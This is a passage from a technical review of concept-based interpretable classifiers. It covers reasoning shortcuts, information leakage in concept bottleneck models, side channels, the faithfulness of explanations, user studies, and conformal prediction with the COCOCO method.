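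Other remedies need neither labels nor new rules. One is to make the network reconstruct the input from its concepts, which discourages it from giving two different digits the same name. The network can still swap names between digits, as long as each digit has its own name. Marconato and Teso (2023) had already discussed the limits of reconstruction and of concept labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. When Bortolotti and colleagues added reconstruction and two similar methods to a model that also learns its rule, neither the concepts nor the rule improved. One of the methods, which trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, did stop it from merging different digits.

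Uncertainty-aware ensembles are meant to reveal shortcuts, not remove them. A method called bears trains several concept predictors, typically five to ten, and rewards them for finding different solutions. One may take pedestrians for red lights while another does the reverse. Averaging their predictions then gives high uncertainty about both concepts but not about green lights, on which all the predictors agree. The overview reports that bears identifies shortcuts much better than other ways of estimating uncertainty. Its main drawback is the need to train several networks. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, and it matches or improves on bears.

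The results for learned rules are weaker. In the odd-or-even task, the ensemble raised the concept score from 0.07 to 0.30 but lowered the rule score from 0.50 to 0.36. On plain addition, which had no shortcuts to reveal, the ensemble lowered the label score from 0.91 to 0.76.

An ensemble can also help make better use of concept labels by identifying which concepts a person should label. Marconato and colleagues report that this works better than choosing concepts by a single model's uncertainty, since a single model often assigns high confidence to its shortcuts. They add that some shortcuts matter more than others. Mistaking a stop sign for a red light rarely changes what a car should do, so when labels are limited, it is better to use them to distinguish red lights from pedestrians.

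## Does a rule-abiding explanation show what the model used?

Even if the concept "feathers" does represent feathers, the model may not have used it to reach its label. An explanation is consistent if it satisfies the rules, correct if its concepts match the input, and faithful if it shows what the model used to reach its label. Each property can hold without the other two, as the cases below show. They again use the rules "feathers or fur, not both" and "bird if and only if feathers".

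| Photograph | Explanation and label | How the model reached the label | The one property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "Feathers, no fur", bird | It classified the image directly, then looked up the usual concepts for "bird" | Consistent |
| Frog | "No feathers, no fur", not a bird | It recognised the pond in the background | Correct |
| Cat | "Feathers and fur", bird | It computed the label from these two values alone | Faithful |

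AGAIN's repair comes close to the first case, since it changes concepts to fit a label that the model has already predicted.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, distinguish two ways faithfulness can fail. The label can depend on information missing from the displayed concepts, or the concepts can depend on parts of the image that a person would not accept as evidence for them.

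### Leakage

Suppose a network's output for "black wings" is 0.62 on crows and 0.58 on ravens. Both values count as "present", so the two birds get the same explanation. The task predictor can still tell them apart. If its score for "crow" is 100 times the output minus 60, crows score 2 and ravens score −2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The explanation is correct and breaks no rule, but the label depends on a difference of 0.04 that the explanation doesn't show. If a person confirms the black wings by setting the output to 1, both birds score 40 and the predictor labels every raven a crow.

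*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that soft concept values carry about the label once the hard values are known. In the example, with equal numbers of crows and ravens, the leakage is one bit, which is enough to identify the bird. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues add a second kind of leakage, in which one concept's output carries extra information about other concepts. They trained models on two concepts and a label that is "yes" if either is present. When the concept loss had a weight of only 0.01, the first concept's output followed the label more closely than the concept itself.

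Researchers first described leakage in 2021. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), Margeloiu and colleagues found it in jointly trained models, and Mahinpei and colleagues then found it in sequentially trained models, whose concept predictor learns without feedback from the label.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which models classified photographs from 100 classes with over 85% accuracy, using random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law as concepts. In these models, one matrix turns image features into concept values and a second turns those values into class scores. Two matrices in a row are equivalent to a single matrix, so with enough concepts the model can match any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step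 to the concept predictor so that the two matrices no longer reduce to one. However, the concept values remain continuous, so they can still leak information.

### Minimal concept bottleneck models

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage results from how these models are trained. Training requires each output zⱼ to predict its concept cⱼ but allows it to contain other information. An output that encoded the whole image would satisfy the concept loss perfectly.

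Their minimal CBM adds a penalty for anything in zⱼ that the true concept does not explain. Training maximises

log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ D(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))

The first term rewards correct labels and the second rewards correct concepts. The third uses D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to measure how far the output's distribution given the image is from its distribution given only the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, both distributions are normal with standard deviation 1, and the second is centred at 3 if the concept is present and at −3 if it is absent. The penalty is then half the squared distance between the network's output and that centre.

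In the example, 0.62 and 0.58 correspond to logits of 0.49 and 0.32. The penalty pulls both towards 3. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each output, which would hide such a small difference. A task predictor that saw one noisy output could tell crows from ravens only 53% of the time.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties out of the concept list. They measured how much the concept outputs reveal about those properties beyond what the true concepts reveal, as a share of the total uncertainty. Each cell in the table gives this leakage, followed by the label accuracy. MPI3D contains images of objects on a robot arm, and the label is the object's shape. CEM represents each concept as a list of numbers.

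| Model | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% / 100% | 19.8% / 72.1% | 3.8% / 77.4% |
| CBM | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| CEM | 43.2% / 100% | 27.2% / 73.1% | 3.9% / 77.5% |
| Autoregressive, hard concepts | 28.2% / 24.2% | 18.2% / 68.9% | 3.9% / 75.5% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7% / 92.7% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 3.4% / 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% / 24.9% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

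On MPI3D, the concepts contain little information about the object's shape, so most of the ordinary CBM's 99.9% accuracy must have come from leakage. The strictest minimal CBM removed the leakage and lost most of the accuracy.

The penalty made little difference on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the network can reach the targets only if it predicts the concepts correctly. It did so every time on MPI3D but only about 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, and its mistakes also carry information about the image.

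The measure can miss leakage too. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the mildest minimal CBM had a measured leakage of only 2.5%, but its accuracy was 100%, compared with about 30% for the strictest one. The measure covers only the omitted properties, such as the colour of the floor, so a concept output can encode the label directly and still get a low leakage score.

### Do hard values or symbolic rules prevent leakage?

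On MPI3D, the autoregressive model leaks as much information as the CBM, but its accuracy is only 24.2%. The leakage figure is for the model's outputs before rounding, while its task predictor receives only zeros and ones. Rounding therefore stopped most of the hidden information from reaching the label.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that hard CBMs cannot leak by definition, whereas *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) states that hard concepts leak too, though less. The difference seems to come from how the models are trained. Parisini and colleagues define a hard CBM as one whose concept predictor learns independently of the label. Without that condition, the concept values can encode the label, and eight zeros and ones are enough to give each of the 200 species in CUB its own code.

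Park tested for leakage by retraining models on shuffled concept labels, which carry no information about the image or the class. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. His latent class model showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" CBM, whose task predictor takes continuous concept scores as input, leaked strongly.

This test cannot detect class information that enters through the concept labels, as it does with CUB's species-wide labels, because shuffling removes that information. Saralajew and colleagues found that classifiers given the true annotations of each photograph identified the species only 37.5% of the time. They then trained a concept predictor on the species-wide labels, without a loss for the class. Its outputs, rounded to zeros and ones, were enough to identify the species 72.6% of the time. The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, since the annotations are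 noisy and a network may detect details that the crowdworker did not record. Still, the gap suggests that much of the information in the "concepts" is about the species.

A fixed symbolic rule gives a different kind of protection. If the task predictor is "bird if and only if feathers", feathers values of 0.62 and 0.58 both lead to "bird", and the rule cannot learn to separate them with a cut-off at 0.60. But if the concept predictor learns from the class labels, it can still change what it outputs as "feathers", as reasoning shortcuts show. The protection also disappears if a black-box network chooses the rule for each input.

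Restricting which concepts can affect which classes also helps, though it does not rule out leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested this in CREAM on photographs of clothing, where a classifier given the true concepts reaches 60% accuracy. They count any accuracy above that as leakage. Without limits on which concepts each class could use, CREAM exceeded 60% by 30 points, or by 8 points when mutually exclusive concepts shared a softmax. With the limits, it reached about 57%, which counts as zero leakage. However, a model that leaks can stay below 60% if it also makes mistakes. The limits would also allow the trick with 0.62 and 0.58, since a single soft value can separate several classes.

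Hard concepts and a fixed rule together guarantee that the label follows from the displayed values, but they don't show how the network arrived at those values.

### Concepts from the wrong part of the image

To find out where concept scores come from, Saralajew and colleagues used a network that computes each score from one small image patch, so they could locate that patch exactly. They trained one version on CUB's species-wide labels and another on the annotations of each photograph, then checked whether the patch lay near the part of the bird that the concept describes.

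| Concepts about | Right place, species-wide labels | Right place, labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |

With species-wide labels, the network took most of its evidence for body, wing and tail concepts from the head. A bird's head is often the best clue to its species, and the species determines all the labels. The concept "black wings" can therefore be correct, consistent with every rule and even decisive for the label when the network used no evidence from the wings.

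The concept scores also revealed less about the species when the patches were smaller. A classifier using only these scores was 72% accurate when the network had access to the whole image, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Part of this drop occurred because the network recognized the concepts less accurately with smaller patches.

A second test blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. CEM's concept score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than after blurring a random area. But the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so CEM was using the blurred part even though its explanation hardly changed.

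### Side channels and how to measure them

Developers often let information bypass the concepts on purpose, because the named concepts rarely determine the class. In the clothing data, for example, "tops" applies to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A side channel gives the task predictor the missing information directly from the input, and CEM's lists of numbers can also carry it. With labels for each photograph, CEM identified 67.5% of CUB's birds, while a classifier given only CEM's displayed concept scores identified 52.2%.

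In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra describe all such models by one formula, in which z is the content of the side channel:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all values of c and z. "Bottleneck mode" replaces p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, so only the concepts can distinguish one input from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same label in both modes. A score of 100% means removing the side channel never changes the predicted label.

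They compared five models on MNIST addition and on photographs of celebrities:

- The Concept Residual Model passes the concepts and a list of unnamed numbers to a neural network.
- The Linear Residual Model does the same with a linear layer.
- CEM mixes its lists of numbers according to the concept values.
- The Deep Concept Reasoner uses its side channel to write a rule.
- The Concept-based Memory Reasoner uses its side channel to choose a rule. In bottleneck mode, it applies every rule in its memory and answers "yes" if any of them is true.

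When trained only for accuracy, the models relied heavily on their side channels. Even the flexible models did so on MNIST addition, where the digits determine the sum, so a side channel is unnecessary. After Debot and Marra penalized differences between the two modes, the flexible models added digits accurately without the side channel. On the photographs, where the concepts are incomplete, developers have to give up some accuracy to make the models less dependent on the side channel.

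The trade-off between accuracy and independence from the side channel can be severe for models with readable task predictors. A linear layer can represent "exactly one of these two concepts" only with the side channel, which can supply "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". On MNIST addition, such models were either accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. The Memory Reasoner had the same problem until the researchers gave it rules from a decision tree, after which it was nearly perfect on both measures.

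In other cases, enforcing independence barely reduces accuracy. When the Linear Residual Model predicted whether a celebrity is young, the penalty lowered its accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75%, and its largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

The SIS needs a baseline to be meaningful. If a model labels 80% of faces "young" and ignores the concepts, bottleneck mode will give every face the same label, probably "young", and the SIS will be 80%. The paper also overstates the precision of the SIS. For an SIS of 60% on 1,000 test images, it gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but its own formula gives about 56% to 64%.

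Leakage scores cannot replace this test. In *Measuring What Matters*, an energy-based model had almost no leakage (0.002, versus 0.052 for a CBM) because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### CREAM's limited side channel

CREAM's side channel has one value for each class, and each value can affect only its own class. During training, CREAM switches off the whole channel at random with probability p, so the model must learn to predict without it. Users can also switch it off at prediction time.

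Kalampalikis and colleagues use Concept Channel Importance to measure the concepts' share of the model's total predictive power. They calculate this share from Shapley values, which average what a channel adds on its own and what it adds to the other channel. Suppose accuracy is 10% with neither channel, 57% with the concepts, 40% with the side channel and 92% with both. The concepts add 47 points on their own and 52 points to the side channel, an average of 49.5. The side channel's average is 32.5, so the concepts' share is 0.60. The researchers recommend keeping this share above 0.5.

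Raising p increased the share and made corrections to concepts more effective. On the clothing data, the side channel raised accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%, close to an ordinary network's 92.7%. Accuracy stayed at that level even when p was close to 1.

Random switching therefore encourages the model to use its concepts but does not stop it from also using the side channel. More than a third of the correct labels on the clothing data still depend on the side channel. For these images, "tops" may be a true and relevant reason, but it does not explain why the model predicted "pullover" rather than "shirt".

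### Is the extra accuracy worth it?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete. People who use a classifier need accurate labels, and a partial explanation is still useful. He calls leakage benign if the extra outputs contain everything about the label that the concepts lack, and each concept's own information stays in the part of the model that a person can correct. To encourage this, he adds a loss that penalizes wrong labels when all the concepts are set to their true values.

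He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts. A leaky model with 500 additional unnamed outputs reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a CBM designed not to leak. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model also benefited from corrections. For each species, the two models shared on average 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, almost as many as two training runs of the non-leaky CBM shared (4.5).

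This comparison is good evidence that the leaky model uses its concepts sensibly, but it does not show that the concepts explain the label. It considers only the largest weights, and 500 small weights can together outweigh those. The small weights presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

Correcting a concept can also make the label wrong. Suppose a network tends to miss feathers on birds in water, and its side channel signals when water is present. The task predictor can learn to reverse the feathers value whenever it receives that signal. If a person then corrects "no feathers" to "feathers", the task predictor reverses the correct value and outputs the wrong label.

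Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when the second of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions holds exactly and the first almost exactly. On CUB, they trained models with his loss and corrected 50 concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. The increases were small, and a new penalty on harmful steps reduced that share to 51.4% while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

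How much the loss of faithfulness matters depends on how people use the explanation. Someone sorting bird photographs may reasonably prefer the more accurate model. Parisini and colleagues give the more worrying example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts about a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not cover. If the model encodes its prediction about spread in the value for tumour grade, a doctor cannot check that prediction and may change it by accident when correcting the grade.

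An explicit side channel is safer here than leakage, because developers can switch it off. They could run the model with and without it for every patient and warn the doctor when the labels differ. If the labels agree, the displayed concepts were enough to produce the recommendation, provided the concept values do not leak extra information.

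## How are these explanations evaluated, and can they state their own uncertainty?

Concept explanations are meant to help people, but most researchers evaluate them without involving people. They compute scores from the model's outputs and the annotations. These scores include AGAIN's rule score, the alignment and correction rates of neural probabilistic circuits, and the fidelity of extracted rules.

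### What the common measures can show

Five measures recur across the field. Developers can improve each of them without making a model easier to understand.

| Measure | What a good result shows | How to get one without making the model easier to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the rules | The explanation contains no known contradiction | Look up concepts that fit the predicted label |
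| Concept accuracy | The concepts match the annotations | Recognise the class and list its usual concepts |
| Rule length | The rule is quick to read | Leave out concepts that the network uses |
| Stability across training runs | The rule does not depend on chance events in training | Return the same general rule every time |
| Class accuracy after corrections | The class depends on the concepts in a sensible way | Train a black-box task predictor on the true concepts |

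*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* justifies short rules by citing research in psychology and decision making that people prefer simple hypotheses. But a short rule helps only if it still describes the model. In the earlier arctic fox example, raising the cut-off for a concept's rescaled share from 0.5 to 0.9 would shorten the rule by removing brown fur, but the network would use brown fur as much as before. Simplifying a rule into an equivalent one avoids this problem because it gives the reader less to read without losing information.

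Instability is also hard to interpret. If black crowns and black throats nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a rule about crowns and the next a rule about throats. The two rules use different concepts but give the same result for almost every bird, and each may describe its own network correctly. The difference matters most to someone who wants to learn about birds from the rule.

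None of these measures detects when a readable formula uses unreadable inputs. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* therefore separates functional interpretability, which concerns the formula, from representation interpretability, which concerns its inputs. A linear layer that relies on a side channel can be easy to read without explaining why the model predicted a class.

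Class accuracy after corrections comes closest to measuring a practical benefit. However, most experiments that measure it simulate a user who corrects every selected concept without error. Testing whether real people behave this way requires studies with participants.

### Studies with human participants

Few researchers have tested concept explanations on people. The studies below all used lists of concepts, sometimes with weights, rather than logical rules.

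One evaluation task is to predict a model's output. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a study with 125 participants recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants decided which concepts were present in a photograph, then used a weighted list of concepts to guess the model's prediction. Different groups saw 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images instead. Participants also chose between explanations that differed in simplicity and correctness. According to *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts. The usual models for the CUB bird photographs have 112.

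People can also use concepts to correct a model permanently. Furby and colleagues describe experiments in which participants deleted concepts from a model after the relations between concepts in its data had changed. Deleting the concepts they chose worked better than deleting concepts at random, and almost as well as automatic methods.

Their own two studies tested whether concept bottleneck models help people make decisions. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions, with help from a model that was right on seven of them. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack, 14 of them with advice from a model. The model was about 99% accurate for some players and about 81% accurate for others. The groups also differed in whether they could see and edit the concepts.

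Furby and colleagues found that concept explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not make them significantly more accurate. They treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust and conclude that this trust was sometimes misplaced. Only 7 of the 12 experts edited any concepts, as did 23 of the 52 players who could. Only 14 of the experts' 93 edits and 29 of the players' 243 changed the model's label.

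With about 13 players per group, this experiment could easily miss a moderate benefit. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger studies. In one, 363 participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones. In the other, 342 sorted photographs of two sparrow species. Sorting emails was a familiar task with vague concepts, such as "time pressure", while sorting sparrows was unfamiliar but had visible concepts, such as "striped chest".

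Each participant classified ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten, so anyone who always followed it would score 80%. It used six concepts and a linear task predictor. Bogani and colleagues assigned each participant at random to one of four kinds of support:

| Support | Emails: accuracy | Sparrows: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
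| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without support. Their lead over people who saw only the label was small enough to be due to chance. They also scored only two or three points more than they would have by copying the model.

The concepts helped people notice some of the model's mistakes. On emails the model misclassified, participants were right 68% of the time when they saw the concepts but could not edit them, and 55% of the time when they saw only the label. The difference for sparrows was not significant.

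Participants edited concepts mainly where the model had made an error, but left most errors uncorrected. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones in the emails, and 33% and 5% in the sparrow photographs. The simulated experts in other experiments are therefore much more thorough than these users. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited anything, the editing group's accuracy on sparrows rose from 83% to 86%, just significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). This exclusion removes less active people from only one group, so the higher accuracy may partly reflect motivation. The researchers reply that the same exclusion did not raise accuracy on the emails. That is weak evidence against a motivation effect, because extra effort may help more in an unfamiliar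 task with visible features.

They also attribute the rise mainly to items that the model got wrong, where accuracy went from 60% to 65%. But these are only a fifth of the items, so they contribute about 1 point to the rise. The other items, where accuracy went from 89% to 91%, contribute about 1.6 points.

Overall trust in the model did not differ between the kinds of support. But in both studies, people who had edited concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the label to agree that the model outperforms a novice. This may be a reasonable reaction to seeing the model's errors.

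CUB assigns labels by species, so a photograph's labels can include features that aren't visible in it. This would probably have confused users, so for the sparrow study the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the annotations by hand.

These results suggest a risk in enforcing rules. If people use implausible concepts to recognize wrong labels, a repair that changes the concepts to fit the label, as AGAIN's does, removes that warning sign. An interface could preserve it by also showing that the original explanation broke a rule. To find out whether consistency helps or harms, researchers would need to show people original and repaired explanations for the same inputs, including inputs with wrong labels.

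### Conformal prediction

A model can also display its uncertainty as a direct warning to people. Its probabilities are often a poor guide, because it can give a wrong answer a high probability, and many people find probabilities hard to interpret. Conformal prediction instead turns the model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

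Suppose that a developer wants 90% coverage and has 99 labelled examples that the model did not learn from.

1. For each example, compute a score that is high when the right answer surprises the model, such as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1.
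3. For a new input, list every answer whose score is at or below the threshold, which here means every answer with a probability of at least 0.1.

If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer.

The coverage guarantee holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets. But the guarantee is an average over inputs, so coverage can be 99% on easy photographs and much lower on hard ones. It also fails if new inputs differ systematically from the labelled examples, as tampered images do.

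### How COCOCO combines concepts and labels

COCOCO, a method by Bortolotti and colleagues, applies conformal prediction to models that derive a label from concepts by a fixed rule. It works with a trained model and returns both a set of labels and a set of concept combinations. The two sets should meet three requirements:

- Consistency: every listed combination leads to a listed label, and every listed label follows from a listed combination.
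- Coverage: each set contains the right answer with a guaranteed probability.
- Conciseness: both sets are as small as possible.

Meeting one or two of these is easy. For example, a set of all possible answers has perfect coverage. Deriving the labels from the concept set ensures consistency but can produce long lists. On chest x-rays, these lists averaged 3.2 of the five possible labels, compared with 1.6 for COCOCO.

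COCOCO first builds the two sets separately. For the concepts, it builds one set per concept and then forms every combination of their members. For all the concepts to be right together 90% of the time, two digits need 95% coverage each. With 112 concepts, each needs 99.91%, which requires at least 1,119 annotated examples per concept and leads to large sets.

A single revision step then compares the sets. If C is the set of concept combinations, Y the set of labels and f the rule, COCOCO keeps

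C′ = {c in C : f(c) is in Y} and Y′ = {y in Y : y = f(c) for some c in C}

Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits. The first image could be a 4 or a 9, the second could be a 5 or a 6, and the label set is {9, 11, 14}.

| Pair | Sum | In the label set? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 9 | yes | kept |
| 4 and 6 | 10 | no | removed |
| 9 and 5 | 14 | yes | kept |
| 9 and 6 | 15 | no | removed |

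COCOCO also removes the label 11, because no listed pair adds up to it. The second digit is a 5 in every remaining pair, so the labels determine a digit that the concept set left uncertain.

COCOCO needs only one pass to make the two sets consistent. It keeps a pair only if its sum is in the label set, and it keeps that sum because the pair supports it. The results are the largest consistent subsets of the original two sets. If no pair supports any label, both sets end up empty.

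### What the guarantee requires

The right concepts remain after the revision if they were in the concept set and the right label was in the label set. If both sets are built for 90% coverage, each condition fails at most 10% of the time, so the guarantee falls to 80% after the revision. In general, when the rules are correct and complete, both revised sets have coverage of at least 1 − α − β, where α and β are the permitted error rates for labels and concepts.

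Wrong or incomplete rules weaken the guarantee further. Let δ be the probability that the rules lead to the right label when the concept set contains the right concepts. The coverage of the label set is then at least

(1 − β)δ − α

When α and β are both 0.1, the guarantee is 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71 if δ is 0.9, and 0.35 if δ is 0.5. If the rules always exclude the right label, the guarantee disappears, even though the sets are still consistent. A similar formula applies to the concepts.

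Bortolotti and colleagues tested incomplete rules on RIVAL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Their rules give dogs and horses the same concepts, and do the same for cars and trucks. If the model picks one class of each pair, the rules lead to the right label about 80% of the time, so the guaranteed coverage (how often the label set contains the right label) is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 62%. COCOCO's label sets had 89% coverage.

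This result does not fit the definition of the method. COCOCO's final labels are a subset of the labels derived from the concept set, so their coverage cannot be higher than that of the derived labels. Yet the reported coverage of the derived labels is only 74%. The software probably keeps both dog and horse during the revision but only one of them in the comparison. If so, the rules never exclude the right label during the revision, δ is 1, and the experiment does not test the weaker guarantee. The same mismatch appears on CIFAR-10, the other dataset with incomplete rules. No dataset was designed with a false rule.

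### Results on eight datasets

The next table gives the results with DeepProbLog. The first four datasets use MNIST digits, and their models learned without concept labels. MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd contain only a few of the possible digit pairs, which allows reasoning shortcuts. The chest x-rays have four concepts, such as "fracture", and the label is how many of them are present. The restaurant reviews have five concepts, and the label is the most common rating among them.

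| Dataset | Possible combinations | DeepProbLog's single answer: all concepts right | Combinations listed, before → after revision | Concept coverage | Labels listed | Label coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST addition | 100 | 98% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| MNIST, odd or even sum | 100 | 3% | 46.8 → 27.9 | 84% | 0.9 | 90% |
| MNIST-Half | 25 | 50% | 25.0 → 2.2 | 89% | 0.9 | 89% |
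| MNIST-EvenOdd | 100 | 13% | 100 → 12.1 | 90% | 1.6 | 90% |
| Chest x-rays | 16 | 47% | 5.3 → 2.9 | 83% | 1.6 | 88% |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,024 | 18% | 75.1 → 53.5 | 83% | 2.3 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 34% | 20.8 → 18.9 | 88% | 1.8 | 90% |
| RIVAL-10 | 128 | 43% | 6.3 → 5.9 | 84% | 1.2 | 89% |

COCOCO's coverage was above 80% everywhere, and its revised sets were always consistent. An earlier method by Ramalingam and colleagues revises only the label set. On the chest x-rays, only 55% of its listed combinations led to a listed label. Its concept coverage was 91%, higher than COCOCO's 83%, because COCOCO removes the right concepts whenever the label set lacks the right label.

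On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's single answer had both digits right only 13% of the time, so a list of 12 pairs is a useful warning that the digits are uncertain. But the list contains no evidence from the digit predictions. The concept set before revision included all 100 pairs, so the revision returned every pair that adds up to a listed sum. The explanation is consistent and has 90% coverage, but anyone who knows the label could work it out by arithmetic. The same happened on MNIST-Half.

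Small sets can be unhelpful too. On MNIST addition, label sets had 0.9 members on average, so at least one input in ten got no answer. Aiming for 90% coverage made the output worse, since DeepProbLog alone was right 98% of the time.

With Logic Tensor Networks, coverage was also above 80% on all eight datasets, but the revision often removed very little. On the chest x-rays, the number of combinations fell from 6.58 to 6.56. The label set before revision contained all five labels, so it could not rule out any concepts. In the task of telling whether a sum is odd or even, the final set contained 50 of the 100 pairs, which is every pair that fits the label.

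### Limiting the size of the sets

A doctor may prefer to fix the length of the list and learn what coverage it has. A variant called COCOCO\* allows this by using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for the right answer, so the probability that it reaches 1/β is at most β. Here it is roughly the answer's score divided by the average score of the right answers in the labelled examples. With β = 0.1, the set leaves out only answers that are at least about ten times as surprising as those right answers are on average. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the method need not divide the permitted error among the concepts.

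On the chest x-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues limited the sets to an average of two labels and five combinations, so an individual patient's sets can be larger. The resulting sets averaged 1.8 labels and 3.6 combinations, with coverage of 91% and 89%. They compare this coverage with theoretical targets of 82% and 77%, but those targets apply to the sets before revision. After revision, the allowed error rates of 18% and 23% add up, so the guaranteed coverage for both sets is about 59%.

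COCOCO also needs annotated concepts to set its thresholds, even for models trained without them. In these experiments, the annotations came from a fifth of the test data. Developers who have such annotations could use some of them in training to prevent reasoning shortcuts.

The experiments measured coverage, size and consistency but did not involve people. A doctor could read three combinations of findings on an x-ray, but few people would read 53 combinations of ratings for one restaurant review.
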